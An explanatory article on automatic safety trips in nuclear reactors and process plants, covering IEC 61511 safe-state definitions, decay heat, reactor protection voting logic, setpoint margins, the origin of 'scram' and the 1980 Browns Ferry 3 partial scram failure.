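# Automatic trips to a safe state in nuclear reactors and process plants

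## What an automatic trip is and why plants have one

An automatic trip shuts down an industrial plant and moves it towards a safe state when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit. Nuclear reactors, refineries, chemical works, gas terminals and large boilers all have trips. A reactor trip, which engineers call a scram, stops the nuclear chain reaction, usually by inserting neutron-absorbing rods into the core. A trip in a process plant more often closes a valve or stops a pump. The shutdown doesn't need anyone's approval, but a person must normally reset the trip and then decide to restart the plant.

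The safe state is the condition in which the plant avoids the hazard in question. It is not always the same as being switched off. For example, a scrammed core still gives out decay heat and needs cooling.

Trips reduce the risk that remains after good design. IEC 61511 is an international standard for trips in process plants, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current edition of its first part, *Functional safety* (2016), states that an inherently safe process is the best protection in most situations, and that protective systems can address the remaining risk. For example, a plant that keeps no flammable gas needs no gas trip, but most plants that burn gas cannot avoid keeping it.

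### Control and protection

Most of the automation in a plant exists to keep it running. For example, a pressure controller on a gas line continually compares the measured pressure with the target and adjusts a valve slightly. Engineers call this layer the basic process control system. ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) defines it as a system that keeps the process operating in the desired manner and performs none of the plant's instrumented safety functions.

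A protection system may go months or years without acting, and its only action is to stop the plant or the part of it in danger. In a reactor, this system is called the reactor protection system, and it consists of the sensors, logic, and breakers or valves that detect the need for a scram and start it. A process plant has a safety instrumented system (SIS) instead. Each task of an SIS, such as closing one fuel valve on high pressure, is called a safety instrumented function (SIF).

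A training slide in Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) shows when each layer of protection takes effect as a reading climbs. Ordinary control keeps the reading within a normal band. Above that band is an alarm level, where an operator should act, then the trip level, then a mechanical shutdown, with the label "Boom" at the top of the slide.

Engineers keep control and protection separate because a control fault is one of the most common reasons protection is needed. If a single pressure sensor served both and stuck at a normal reading, the controller would let the pressure rise and the trip would not activate. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes how this rule applies to reactors. Control systems in these reactors may use a signal from a protection sensor, but only through an isolation amplifier, a device that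 keeps a short circuit or stray voltage on the control side from reaching the protection side, and the signal never returns to the protection side. If a failed protection instrument upsets the plant, the protection system must still work after one further, independent failure.

### One trip from sensor to valve

In a furnace that burns natural gas, a regulator holds the gas at the burners at 1 bar. (The numbers here are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary.) If the regulator sticks open, the pressure climbs. If it climbs far enough, the flames lift off the burners and go out, and unburned gas collects in the hot, air-filled furnace, where it can explode.

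A pressure transmitter on the pipe, separate from the regulator's own sensor, turns the pressure into an electrical signal. A logic solver compares this signal with the setpoint, the value that triggers the trip, say 1.5 bar. Many plants use several transmitters and voting logic so that no single faulty instrument determines whether the plant trips. In normal operation, the logic solver's output powers a solenoid valve, a small electrically operated valve that keeps compressed air in the actuator of the main fuel valve. When the pressure rises above the setpoint, the logic solver switches its output off, the solenoid valve lets the air escape, and a spring drives the fuel valve shut. The fuel valve, with its solenoid and actuator, is the final element, which IEC (2003), the first edition of the standard, defines as the part that carries out the physical action needed to reach a safe state.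 Without gas, the burners go out and the furnace cools.

This trip works by removing current, so a cut cable or a blown fuse also closes the valve. Reactor designers use the same principle. In the Westinghouse plants that the NRC manual covers, an electronic switch compares each reading with its setpoint and turns off when the reading passes it. If enough switches turn off, breakers open, the mechanisms holding the rods lose power, and the rods fall into the core. Such a system is most likely to fail by losing input power, which leaves it in a safe or otherwise acceptable state. The design also causes some spurious trips, which stop a plant that was in no danger.

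### Process safety time and human reaction time

If the furnace could explode 30 seconds after the regulator sticks, its process safety time is 30 seconds. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) gives the formal definition as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. This time depends only on the process, so a faster valve does not lengthen it.

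The whole trip has to finish within that time. According to IET's *SIF Response Time Calculations* (2026), the standards require that a SIF's response time not exceed the process safety time. Dearden's *Specifying SIF Response Time* (2022) reports a stricter rule of thumb, under half the process safety time, which he considers a judgement about how cautious to be. According to EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, the response also has to be fast enough in the worst case. A valve that has stood open for three years may close more slowly than it did on the test bench.

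If the furnace's setpoint is 1.5 bar and the pressure reaches it 6 seconds after the fault, the gas is off at 11.5 seconds, because the transmitter and logic take 1.5 seconds and the valve takes 4. If the setpoint is raised to 2.5 bar, which the pressure reaches only after 20 seconds, the same equipment shuts off the gas at 25.5 seconds, with less than 5 seconds to spare. For this reason, PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) splits the process safety time into the time the process takes to reach the setpoint and the time then left for the trip. The people who write the IEC 61511 standard seem to have run into the same difficulty. In the *Functional Safety Podcast*, produced by the consultancy Kenexis, a participant in the standard's revision calls the present definition of process safety time only partially helpful for setting equipment speeds and describes a new term, "maximum equipment response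 time".

The response takes much longer if a person replaces the logic solver. Someone waiting for a light with a finger on a button can press it in well under a second, but a furnace operator first has to notice the alarm, work out whether the pressure or the instrument is at fault, decide that the fault justifies losing a day's production, and reach the right control. Thirty seconds might be enough on a good day, but for an unexpected fault it is more realistic to allow minutes.

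Automatic trips are also useful against slow hazards, because they can be more reliable than operators. If a tank takes four hours to overfill, an operator has plenty of time to close the inlet, but may miss the alarm, disbelieve it, or put off an expensive decision in the hope that the reading will come down. The 2016 edition of the standard makes some allowance for this, Primatech notes, by calling for an analysis of human reliability wherever a plant credits an operator's action with cutting a risk more than tenfold.

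Under the IEC's 2003 definitions, a human action can form part of an SIS, provided the designers count the operator's availability and reliability in the system's performance. Kenexis describes a long-running dispute in the standards committee over whether an alarm that prompts an operator to push a button is a safety instrumented function. Ed Marszal, the company's president, thinks such an alarm is not one, because it has no automatic loop.

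### Chain reactions and delayed neutrons

Reactors have their own version of the timing problem, and it takes a little physics to see it. A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron may split, which releases energy and two or three new neutrons. If on average exactly one of these goes on to split another nucleus, the chain reaction runs at a steady rate and the reactor is "critical". Physicists write *k* for that average. Reactivity measures the distance from steady running:

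ρ = (k − 1) / k

A reactor's power stays constant at zero reactivity, rises at positive reactivity, and falls at negative reactivity. Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons, such as cadmium or boron. Pushing them in normally lowers the reactivity, and pulling them out raises it.

How fast the power changes depends on *k* and on the time from one generation of neutrons to the next. Enrico Fermi, the physicist in charge of the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, reported in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) that it had a *k* of about 1.0006 with every rod out. He found that the power took about a minute to double, much longer than *k* and the generation time would suggest. At that *k*, the neutron population needs ln 2 / ln 1.0006, or about 1,155, generations to double. A generation in a graphite reactor takes roughly a thousandth of a second, so the power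 should have doubled in little more than one second.

Delayed neutrons account for the difference. Nearly all the neutrons from fission are "prompt", meaning they come out at the moment of splitting. A small fraction, β, comes out later, as the fragments decay. For uranium-235, β is about 0.0065 and the average delay is around 13 seconds. Averaged over all the neutrons, the delay adds about 0.085 seconds (0.0065 × 13) to a generation. With this delay included, 1,155 generations take some 100 seconds, a crude estimate but the right order of magnitude.

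All this holds only while the reactivity stays well below β. Chicago Pile-1 had a reactivity of about 0.0006, less than a tenth of β, so its chain reaction could grow only as the delayed neutrons arrived. Once reactivity exceeds β, the prompt neutrons alone can sustain a growing reaction. An early paper, *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, puts the doubling time at minutes or perhaps seconds below β and at a small fraction of a second above it.

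A trip has time to work in a reactor below that line, and sometimes a person does too. Above it, rods that need a second or two to enter the core arrive too late, and only the core's own physics can act soon enough (for example, fuel that absorbs more neutrons as it heats). A trip therefore has to start early. One sign of trouble is how fast power is rising. A history from Idaho National Laboratory describes a reactor set to shut down automatically if the doubling period (the time power takes to double), the water temperature or the water flow reached a preset value.

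### Chicago Pile-1 and the word "scram"

Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1 from graphite and uranium in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground, and started it on 2 December 1942. It already had both a control layer and a protection layer. For control, motors moved one rod in when the neutron intensity rose above the desired level and out when it fell below. For protection, catches held two safety rods outside the pile against the pull of weights. If the intensity rose too high, the catches released and the weights pulled the rods in.

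A protection engineer today would recognize the wiring. According to the instrument group's appendix to Fermi's report, the group used separate sets of instruments for recording, control and safety. Three safety circuits, each with its own neutron detector, acted on a common line, and a break anywhere in that line sent in all the rods. The safety rods took about 2 seconds to go in, and the control rod took 20. The group also wired one safety rod so that nobody could withdraw it unless the intensity was low, an early example of making a shutdown harder to undo than to start.

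The instrument group said they built elaborate controls for the first pile because they did not know at the outset how it would behave. Slow human reactions do not explain the design, since the power doubled only once a minute and the physicists found it so easy to hold the pile steady by hand that the automatic controller saw little use. Not knowing how a reactor will behave is a decent argument for automatic protection even where a person could probably keep up.

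On the day, the team added manual safeguards. Norman Hilberry stood on the balcony with an axe, ready to cut the rope that held back an emergency rod, and three men waited on a platform, ready to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. The earliest automatic trip in the accounts cited here was spurious. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), which draws on interviews with participants, the automatic rod slammed into the pile late that morning as the count climbed, because someone had set its trip point too low. Fermi then sent everyone to lunch. The Department's *CP-1 Goes Critical* tells the same story, and an account in Time says the pile had not yet reached criticality.

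The accounts disagree about how the successful run ended that afternoon. In both Department of Energy histories, the pile ran for 28 minutes at about half a watt until Fermi ordered the emergency rod in. In Fermi's own report, the automatic safety device operated and the safety rods ended the reaction. His version deserves more weight because it was written closer to the event. The report's appendix describes a rod still to be tried in the second pile, so it dates from soon after the run, while the interviews took place after the war.

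According to a well-known story, Fermi coined "scram" as an acronym for "Safety Control Rod Axe Man", after Hilberry and his axe. The NRC's glossary once gave this as fact (*Scram*, 2007), but the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, investigated the story for NRC's *Putting the Axe to the 'Scram' Myth* and doubted it. Hilberry heard it only years later, at second hand. Leona Marshall Libby, who was there, credited the term to Volney Wilson, who led the instrument work. Warren Nyer, one of the men with the cadmium solution, called the axe-man tale "a bunch of baloney" and remembered someone asking Wilson what to do after pushing the big red button on his panel. "You scram out of here," Wilson replied. These accounts of a joke were recalled in old age, and Wellock claims only that the slang origin is likely. The instrument group's appendix supports that origin, because it labels the shutdown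 circuit the "SCRAM" line, and the axe had nothing to do with that circuit.

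## What makes a state safe

IEC 61511 defines a safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved". That sounds circular, but the standard defines safety separately. The 2003 edition defined it as freedom from unacceptable risk. The 2016 edition, as Ed Marszal reads it on the Kenexis podcast, changed this to freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". Under both definitions, a safe state can still carry some risk. Marszal prefers "tolerable" because accepting something implies being content with it, while people tolerate things they have no good way to avoid. The standard treats the two words as synonyms.

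In the 2003 text, a safety function achieves or maintains a safe state "with respect to a specific hazardous event". According to another Kenexis episode, engineers who specify a SIF must name a stable state that avoids that event or sufficiently limits its consequences. A furnace with its fuel valve shut is safe against a gas explosion, but it can still burn anyone who touches it.

According to the notes to the definition, a process may pass through several intermediate safe states before the final one, and some safe states exist only while something keeps controlling the process, whether briefly or indefinitely. Both points date from 2003. The 2016 edition adds that a state which is safe for one function may make a different hazardous event more likely. (A 2013 ISO technical report, which IADC Lexicon's *Safe State* reproduces, has nearly the same note.) Whether a state is safe therefore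 depends on the hazard, the support available and the length of time considered.

### Off, de-energized and harmless

Most safety functions stop something, but turning everything off does not always make a plant safe. On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal gives the examples of units that need an injection of steam and storage vessels that need a blanket of nitrogen. Another of his examples is a vessel full of flammable vapour that is too rich to burn. If operators simply stop the process and open the vessel, air gets in and dilutes the vapour until it can ignite. They may have to dilute the vapour with nitrogen in steps before letting air in.

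"De-energized" is a closer match, since a power cut would also have closed the fuel valve in the earlier furnace example. But if the safe state needs a blower or a fire pump to run, a power cut prevents it. Engineers call a function that needs power to act "energize-to-trip". Marszal says in a later Kenexis episode that the phrase "fail safe" makes people feel good, but that nobody can really guarantee it.

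A safe state needn't be harmless either. In the standard, a fault that triggers a needless trip is a "safe failure". Marszal prefers "spurious failure", because shutting down a plant is not necessarily safe. Under the 2016 notes, where a trip makes another hazard more likely, designers can account for the added risk when they set a limit on how often the trip may act needlessly.

### Decay heat in a scrammed reactor

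The IEC lists power generation among the industries its standard covers, but only non-nuclear generation, so it did not write the definition for reactors. The definition still fits them well. *Basic Concepts of Nuclear Safety* names three things that a nuclear plant must always do: control reactivity, remove heat from the fuel, and confine radioactive material. A scram controls reactivity, but it cannot stop the fragments of nuclei that have already split from decaying and heating the fuel.

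A common approximation for this decay heat, usually called the Way-Wigner formula, is

P / P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the reactor's thermal power before shutdown, P is the decay heat, t is the time since shutdown and T is the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. For a reactor that produced 3,000 MW of heat for a year, T is about 31.5 million seconds. An hour after shutdown, the first term in the brackets is 0.194 and the second is 0.032. Multiplying the difference by 0.066 gives a little over 1% of full power, or 32 MW.

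| Time since shutdown | Decay heat after a year at 3,000 MW | Decay heat after one day at 3,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 119 MW | 105 MW |
| 1 hour | 32 MW | 18 MW |
| 1 day | 14 MW | 3 MW |
| 1 week | 8 MW | 0.4 MW |

The reactor's running time before the trip has little effect on decay heat in the first seconds, when short-lived fission fragments supply most of it. The effect is much larger later, because a reactor that has run for only a day has built up little longer-lived material.

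Hokkaido University's *Borst-Wheeler関数による崩壊熱の予測精度* (2025) gives the range of the Borst-Wheeler decay heat formula as 1 second to about 12 days after shutdown, with a reputed accuracy of 20%. In the paper's own check, the formula agreed well with a simulation that tracked 1,300 fission products and 21 heavier nuclides. The university credits the formula to Borst and Wheeler. It is usually named after Way and Wigner, but that may well be wrong, because according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat*, neither of the papers cited for their authorship appears to contain it. Argonne also expects formulas of this type to overestimate the heat, which is safer than underestimating it when sizing a cooling system. It expects them to be off by a factor of two or less, with the larger errors at long cooling times.

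For more exact work, engineers use a standard that, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Decay Heat*, sums 23 exponential terms for each of four fissionable isotopes. The simple formula also leaves out the fissions that delayed neutrons keep causing for the first few minutes after a scram, so the reactor produces more heat in those minutes than decay alone would.

One percent of full power, 32 MW in this example, boils away about 14 kg of water every second. Over the first day, the decay heat equals the heat from about nine minutes at full power, enough to boil off about 740 tonnes of water already at 100 °C. The heat stays significant for weeks and even months, according to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, and without adequate cooling it can melt the fuel.

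On 11 March 2011, an earthquake triggered automatic scrams in the three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and the chain reactions stopped as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the station's backup power equipment, and the fuel in all three reactors eventually melted. Unit 1 melted first because its isolation condensers (a backup cooling system) were not working.

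Those scrams made the reactors safe from a runaway chain reaction, but the fuel was safe from melting only as long as cooling lasted. Keeping the chain reaction stopped can also require further action. In a pressurized-water reactor, the core gains reactivity as it cools and as xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, decays, so operators add boron to the water to compensate.

### A vent that must not stay open

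Decay heat becomes dangerous when support for the safe state fails, but in other plants the trip's own action becomes dangerous if it goes on too long. Marszal's example, from the Kenexis podcast, is an electrolyser, which uses electric current to split water into hydrogen and oxygen and keeps the two gases apart with a membrane. If something blocks the hydrogen outlet, pressure rises on the hydrogen side. In the worst case, the membrane fails and hydrogen enters the oxygen, where a weak spark could ignite it. A high-pressure trip prevents this by venting the hydrogen straight up into the open air.

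When a trip opens the electrolyser's vent valve, the pressure falls, which removes the original hazard. But if the vent stays open long enough, the pressure drops so far that air flows back down the pipe into the hydrogen. Hydrogen burns in air at concentrations from roughly 4% to 75%, so a space full of hydrogen becomes flammable once about a quarter of the gas in it is air. The electrolyser could then explode with the valve still in the position the trip put it in.

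Marszal proposes either having the system close the vent automatically, a rare exception to the usual rule that a person resets a trip, or redefining the safe state. Closing the vent may not be enough, because the pressure will climb again if the current is still on and the outlet is still blocked. Under a fuller definition, the trip might cut the current, hold the vent open until the pressure falls to somewhat above atmospheric, and then close it. The open vent would be an intermediate safe state, and the closed, idle cell would be the final one. Hydrogen slowly diffuses through the membrane, so even the idle cell might not stay safe forever, and operators may need to flush it with nitrogen.

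For cases like this, Marszal suggests asking whether the final element could stay in its safe position indefinitely without creating a new hazard. This test works well for the vent, but it would miss decay heat. Control rods can sit in a core for years without creating a hazard, and the fuel around them can still melt for lack of cooling. A designer therefore has to consider the whole process as well as the valve or the rod.

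### A fired heater and a chemical reactor

A fired heater, a furnace that heats a fluid flowing through tubes, comes closest to being safe simply when it is off. On a trip, two block valves in series shut off the fuel gas, and a bleed valve between them opens so that any gas leaking past the first valve can escape. Springs can hold all three valves in these positions without power. The training text *Decay Heat* contrasts reactors with fossil-fuel plants, where heat generation ends when combustion ends. The heater's hot brickwork still holds some heat, which can bake oil onto the inside of the tubes if the flow has also stopped.

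In the Kenexis episode on safe states, Marszal counts only the two block valves as part of the safety function. He looks for the smallest set of actions that prevents the specific hazard, and opening the bleed valve does not prevent the explosion. That seems right for the first minutes. If the heater stands idle for days, the bleed valve matters more, because a block valve that leaks slightly can let gas into the furnace over that time. Such leakage is one reason to purge a heater before relighting it. Marszal calls purging best practice in the Kenexis episode on resets, but admits that some operators skip it.

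A chemical reactor is harder to make safe if its contents go on reacting after the feed stops. Suppose a vessel holds 5,000 kg of liquid at 60 °C, and a pump slowly adds a second chemical, which reacts with the first and gives off heat. (These numbers are invented.) If the reaction runs more slowly than the feed, unreacted chemical builds up. Then the cooling fails, and a trip stops the feed with 300 kg still unreacted. If each kilogram releases 2,000 kJ, and the mixture takes 2 kJ to warm one kilogram by one degree, the temperature will rise by

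ΔT = (300 × 2,000) / (5,000 × 2) = 60 °C

The mixture would end up at 120 °C. If it starts to decompose at 110 °C, giving off gas and more heat, the vessel may burst even with its feed valve shut. With only 50 kg unreacted, the temperature would rise by 10 °C, and stopping the feed would be enough. Whether "feed off" is a safe state depends on how much unreacted material the vessel holds when the trip acts. A designer can limit that amount by adding the chemical more slowly or running the reaction hotter.

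After a scram, the decay heat in a nuclear core falls on a known schedule whatever the temperature of the fuel, so engineers can calculate in advance how much cooling the core will need. Many chemical reactions, by contrast, roughly double in speed with every 10 °C rise, so a chemical reactor that loses its cooling needs more and more cooling until the reactants run out. The design may have to keep the coolant and stirrer running after the trip, or provide a way to release the pressure or stop the reaction chemically. Marszal briefly mentions a runaway reaction, for which the safe position of the depressuring valve is open.

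### Questions to answer before calling a state safe

A designer who wants to call a state safe should be able to answer at least these questions:

- Which hazardous event does the state prevent, and which does it leave possible or make more likely?
- What has to keep working, and would it survive whatever caused the trip? A power cut that trips a chemical reactor may also stop its cooling pumps.
- How long will the state last, and what happens then? Marszal describes in the Kenexis episode on safe states how an oil plant with an overfull separator can divert incoming crude to an emergency tank. If the tank has room for 2,000 cubic metres and the crude arrives at 500 cubic metres an hour, the plant has four hours before someone, or a further trip, must shut the wells.
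- What if other trips act at the same time? A flare system that can take gas from two vessels may not cope with ten. The pressure in the shared pipe rises, and a vessel that cannot empty into it may rupture. IEC 61511 requires designers to identify such combinations, but Kenexis calls them the checklist item that most hazard studies forget. Marszal's explanation is that study teams follow one scenario at a time from beginning to end.
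- How will operators know that the plant has reached the state and is still in it? At Three Mile Island in 1979, a control-room lamp went out when a relief valve received its signal to close. The valve had stuck open, and the scrammed reactor went on losing cooling water through it for more than two hours.

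## How a reactor decides to scram and carries it out

A pressurized-water reactor keeps its cooling water at about 155 bar, which keeps it liquid at 300 °C. If the pressure drops too far, for example through a pipe leak, a film of steam can form on the hot fuel rods. Steam carries heat away much less well than water, so the fuel under the film may overheat. Engineers express the safety margin as the ratio of the heat flow through the fuel's surface that would produce the film to the actual heat flow. According to *Westinghouse RPS System Description*, the low-pressure trip in a typical Westinghouse plant with four coolant loops is meant to keep this ratio from falling below 1.30.

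### From a low reading to falling rods

Four transmitters measure the pressure in the pressurizer, the vessel that maintains the pressure of the cooling water. Each belongs to a separate channel, a chain of instruments with its own wiring, equipment rack and power supply. At the end of each channel, an electronic switch called a bistable compares the reading with the setpoint. In the newer Westinghouse systems that the NRC manual covers, the bistable puts out 128 volts while the reading is normal and no voltage once the reading reaches the setpoint.

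Each of the four bistables sends its low-pressure signal to two logic cabinets, train A and train B. A train acts only when at least two of the four signals have gone to zero. Engineers call this coincidence logic, or voting logic, and write the rule as two-out-of-four (2oo4).

Each train controls one trip breaker, a heavy electrical switch on the line that powers the rod drives. The two breakers are in series, so either one can cut the power. An undervoltage coil keeps each breaker closed as long as current flows through the coil. When the train stops that current, the breaker opens and the drives release 40 to 60 clusters of control rods, which drop into the core under their own weight.

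Every step from the bistable to the rods trips by losing power, as in the earlier furnace example, a principle engineers call de-energize-to-trip. This principle does not help if a bistable sticks in the "on" state or a breaker jams. Each breaker also has a second coil, the shunt trip coil, which opens the breaker when it receives current. Plants made this coil respond to automatic trips after both breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open in 1983. A dead battery disables the shunt coil but makes the undervoltage coil act, and the shunt coil still works if the undervoltage coil fails. A jammed breaker mechanism defeats both coils, so the other train's breaker then has to open.

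### When one channel fails

Suppose the low-pressure setpoint is 130 bar (an invented figure) and one of the four channels is faulty. The effect on the vote depends on which way the channel has failed or what a technician has done to it.

| Condition of one channel | Its signal to the logic | What the other three must do to trip the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter fails low | Trip, all the time | One of three must trip |
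| Transmitter fails high | No trip, whatever the pressure | Two of three must trip |
| Technician bypasses it | No longer counts | Two of three must trip |
| Technician places it in trip | Trip, for as long as the test lasts | One of three must trip |

A transmitter that fails low sets off an alarm, so operators know about it, but one more false signal will shut down the plant. One that fails high is more dangerous, especially if it sticks at a believable 155 bar. Technicians look for such faults by comparing the four readings. If they miss one and bypass a second channel for testing, both remaining channels have to work for the reactor to trip.

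For a high-pressure trip, the dangerous transmitter is instead the one that fails low. A single transmitter may serve both the low-pressure and high-pressure trips, and then no failure of it is safe for both.

NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual for plants by another manufacturer, Combustion Engineering, explains the choice of four channels. With one channel, a single fault can block the trip. With two channels, either of which can trip the reactor, a single fault can cause a needless shutdown, and testing one channel leaves only the other. With two-out-of-three logic, which requires two of three channels to trip, a single fault can neither block a scram nor cause one. During a test, though, the technician puts one channel in the tripped state, and a false signal from either of the other two will then scram the reactor. With a fourth channel, technicians can bypass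 one and still have two-out-of-three protection.

Westinghouse plants often test a channel by placing it in trip instead. This errs towards shutting down, because the logic becomes one-out-of-three during the test and any one of the remaining channels can scram the reactor. Two of the neutron trips used at low power have only two channels each, and placing one in trip would scram the reactor, so those channels have bypass switches. Bypassing one channel leaves only the other to trigger that trip.

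### Single failures and separation

A protection system meets the single-failure criterion if no single fault within it can prevent a needed trip. To meet it, designers use voting logic and also make the channels independent, because one fire could destroy all four pressure signals if they ran through the same cable tray. In a Westinghouse plant, the cables for redundant channels follow separate routes and pass through the containment wall at different places.

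According to its safety report, PBAPS's *Control and Instrumentation* (2019), the Peach Bottom boiling-water plant in Pennsylvania keeps duplicate sensors independent by running their wires in separate metal conduits. Losing all the cables at one point in the containment wall cannot prevent a scram. Where machinery might throw off fragments, cables for redundant safety equipment must be 20 feet (6 metres) apart or have a barrier equal to six inches of reinforced concrete between them.

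Testing also threatens independence, since technicians work on both trains. To test a Westinghouse trip breaker without shutting down the plant, they first close a bypass breaker alongside it so that current keeps reaching the rods. The train that isn't being tested controls this bypass breaker and can still open it. If someone also closes the second bypass breaker, both bypass breakers open automatically, because otherwise neither train could cut the power.

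The criterion covers one fault at a time, so it largely leaves out common-cause failures, such as a maintenance error repeated on every channel or a manufacturing defect in all four bistables. One defence is diversity, which means using different equipment or different measurements to detect the same trouble. For instance, a leak that lowers the pressure in the cooling system also raises the pressure in the containment building. A reactor with trips on both pressures can still shut down safely if every pressure transmitter on the pressurizer fails, provided the containment trip comes soon enough.

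### Where to put the setpoint

A trip at 130 bar does not stop the pressure at 130 bar. The signal takes time to pass through the electronics, the rods take time to fall, and the transmitter may be reading a little high. For a pressure that is falling, the setpoint *S* therefore has to satisfy

S ≥ L + r × t + e

Here L is the lowest pressure the safety analysis allows, r is how fast the pressure falls in the worst case considered, t is the delay before the scram takes effect, and e is the allowance for measurement error. If L is 120 bar and the pressure falls by 2 bar a second, it falls by 6 bar during a 3-second delay.

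Engineers usually combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, since the errors are unlikely all to be at their worst in the same direction. With errors of 2 bar in the transmitter, 1 bar in the electronics and 2 bar from drift between calibrations, e is √(4 + 1 + 4), or 3 bar. The setpoint must then be at least 129 bar. Simply adding the errors would give 131 bar. (All these numbers are invented.)

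The delay is easier to check than some of the other terms. The NRC manual reports that start-up tests at several plants found shorter response times than the safety analyses had assumed.

A setpoint too close to normal operation causes needless scrams. PBAPS describes Peach Bottom's low-water setting as far enough below the normal level to avoid spurious scrams, and high enough above the fuel to allow for water lost afterwards. Some trips avoid this trade-off by detecting the cause of a disturbance instead of waiting for its effect. When the valves that feed steam to the turbine close suddenly, the pressure in a boiling-water reactor rises and collapses steam bubbles in the core, which increases the reactivity. At Peach Bottom, the movement of these valves triggers a scram before the pressure or the neutron count reaches its limit.

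In the Combustion Engineering plants, the overpower trip setpoint moves to stay about 10 percentage points above the current power, with a minimum of about 30% and a maximum of 106.5%. As power falls, the setpoint follows it down automatically. As power rises, an operator has to press a button to raise the setpoint another step, so relaxing the protection takes a deliberate act.

### General Electric's hydraulic scram

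A boiling-water reactor boils water in the core and sends the steam to the turbine. Equipment for drying the steam fills the space above the core, so the control rods enter from below, and gravity would pull them out. General Electric, which designed the American plants of this type, uses water pressure to push them in.

Each rod sits on a piston. In a scram, one valve admits high-pressure water beneath the piston, and another lets the water above it escape into the scram discharge volume, a set of large, normally empty pipes. Compressed air holds both valves shut. NRC's *General Electric RPS System Description* explains that two small solenoid valves control the air for each rod, and that the air escapes only when both lose power. The water valves then open and the pressure drives the rod upwards. At Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama, which had 185 rods, a rod normally took less than 3 seconds to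 travel 90% of its full distance.

Trip system A controls one of the two solenoids on each rod, and trip system B controls the other. For a typical measurement, such as the water level, sensors A and C feed trip system A, and sensors B and D feed trip system B. Either of a system's two sensors can trip it, and the reactor scrams when both systems have tripped. Engineers call this arrangement "one out of two taken twice".

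Like 2oo4 logic, this arrangement has four sensors and can scram the reactor on signals from two of them. But only four of the six possible pairs cause a scram. The other two pairs, A with C and B with D, produce a half scram, in which every rod loses power to one solenoid and no rod moves. Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, points out that it therefore takes signals from three sensors to guarantee a scram.

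The difference also matters when sensors fail to respond. General Electric's logic tolerates any single failure but not every double failure. If A and C are both stuck at a normal reading, trip system A cannot trip on that measurement, however low the water gets. Two-out-of-four logic would still trip on the two good sensors.

Different measurements share the trip systems, which partly makes up for this weakness. A high-pressure signal in trip system A and a high containment pressure signal in trip system B together cause a scram. In the Combustion Engineering plants, by contrast, two channels for the same measurement have to trip.

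General Electric also added two backup scram valves to insert the rods if the solenoid valves on individual rods stick. The backup valves release the air from the pipe that supplies all the rods, and unlike the solenoid valves, they need electric power to act. The shunt coil in a Westinghouse breaker is a similar backup, which opens the breaker if the undervoltage coil fails.

### Browns Ferry 3, June 1980

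On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3 were shutting down the reactor to work on its feedwater system. At about 35% power, they scrammed it by hand, a routine step. The rods on the west side of the core went in, but 76 on the east side stopped short, according to the NRC's *Failure of 76 of 185 Control Rods to Fully Insert* (1980). The operators needed four scrams over 14 minutes to get all the rods in.

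The electrical part of the protection system had worked. It sent the signal, and operators saw that the valves on the east side had opened. Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, traced the failure to the discharge pipes on that side, which were already nearly full of water. The pistons pushed the rods up until the pipes could take no more of the water from above the pistons.

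Nobody had measured how much water was in the pipes before the scram, so Lanik had to infer it from how long the water took to reach the high-level switches in a collecting tank. It had taken 42 to 54 seconds after earlier scrams but took 19 seconds this time, which was consistent with the pipes having been almost full.

Lanik also checked his explanation against the later scrams. Between attempts, the operators had reset the scram, which closed the valves and let the pipes drain. At the normal rate of about 44 litres a minute, the 93 seconds before the second scram would have freed 68 litres of space, and the 53 seconds before the third would have freed 39. Based on General Electric's tests, the rod movements in those two scrams would have required about 78 and 34 litres. The figures are close enough to make the explanation convincing. By the same method, Lanik estimated that the east side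 had some 150 litres of free space at the first scram, compared with over 1,100 normally.

Four level switches in the collecting tank were supposed to prevent this by scramming the reactor before the discharge pipes filled. But the tank was on the west side, connected to the east side by a narrow pipe about 46 metres long with very little slope. Water could leak into the eastern pipes faster than it could run down to the tank, and the tank could drain as fast as the water arrived. The eastern pipes could therefore fill without triggering the trip, even if all four switches and the voting logic worked perfectly.

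Lanik never established why the water had collected, although the most likely cause was a blocked drain or vent. Lochbaum writes in *Fission Stories #107* that the Reactor Safety Study, a large American risk assessment of the 1970s, had estimated the chance of blocked discharge piping interfering with a shutdown at less than one in 10 million. At that rate, the chance of such an event in 10,000 scrams would have been only about one in a thousand, so it seems much more likely that the estimate was too low.

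The inspections that followed found unrelated faults at other plants. NRC's *Issue 41* reports that two of the four level switches at Hatch 2 had collapsed floats, and that wrong parts had disabled the backup scram valves at both Peach Bottom reactors. Earlier scrams had not revealed these faults, probably because the main valves had worked and the discharge pipes had been empty.

Lanik's office also found a weakness in the fail-safe air system. The rods would go in if air pressure was lost completely, but if it fell to roughly 3 bar and stayed there, the outlet valves might open slightly and let water leak past the pistons without moving the rods. In the worst case he considered, about 1,400 litres a minute would enter the discharge pipes, and the reactor could lose its ability to scram within minutes. De-energize-to-trip systems work well when the supply is either on or off, but a partial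 loss may do harm without causing a trip.

In January 1981, the NRC ordered plants to install an automatic scram on low air pressure, which acts before the discharge pipes can fill. The long-term changes included a better connection between these pipes and the level instruments, and sensors of more than one type. Operators also needed instructions for a scram that only partly worked, which the emergency procedures at Browns Ferry 3 had not covered.

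### A second way to shut down

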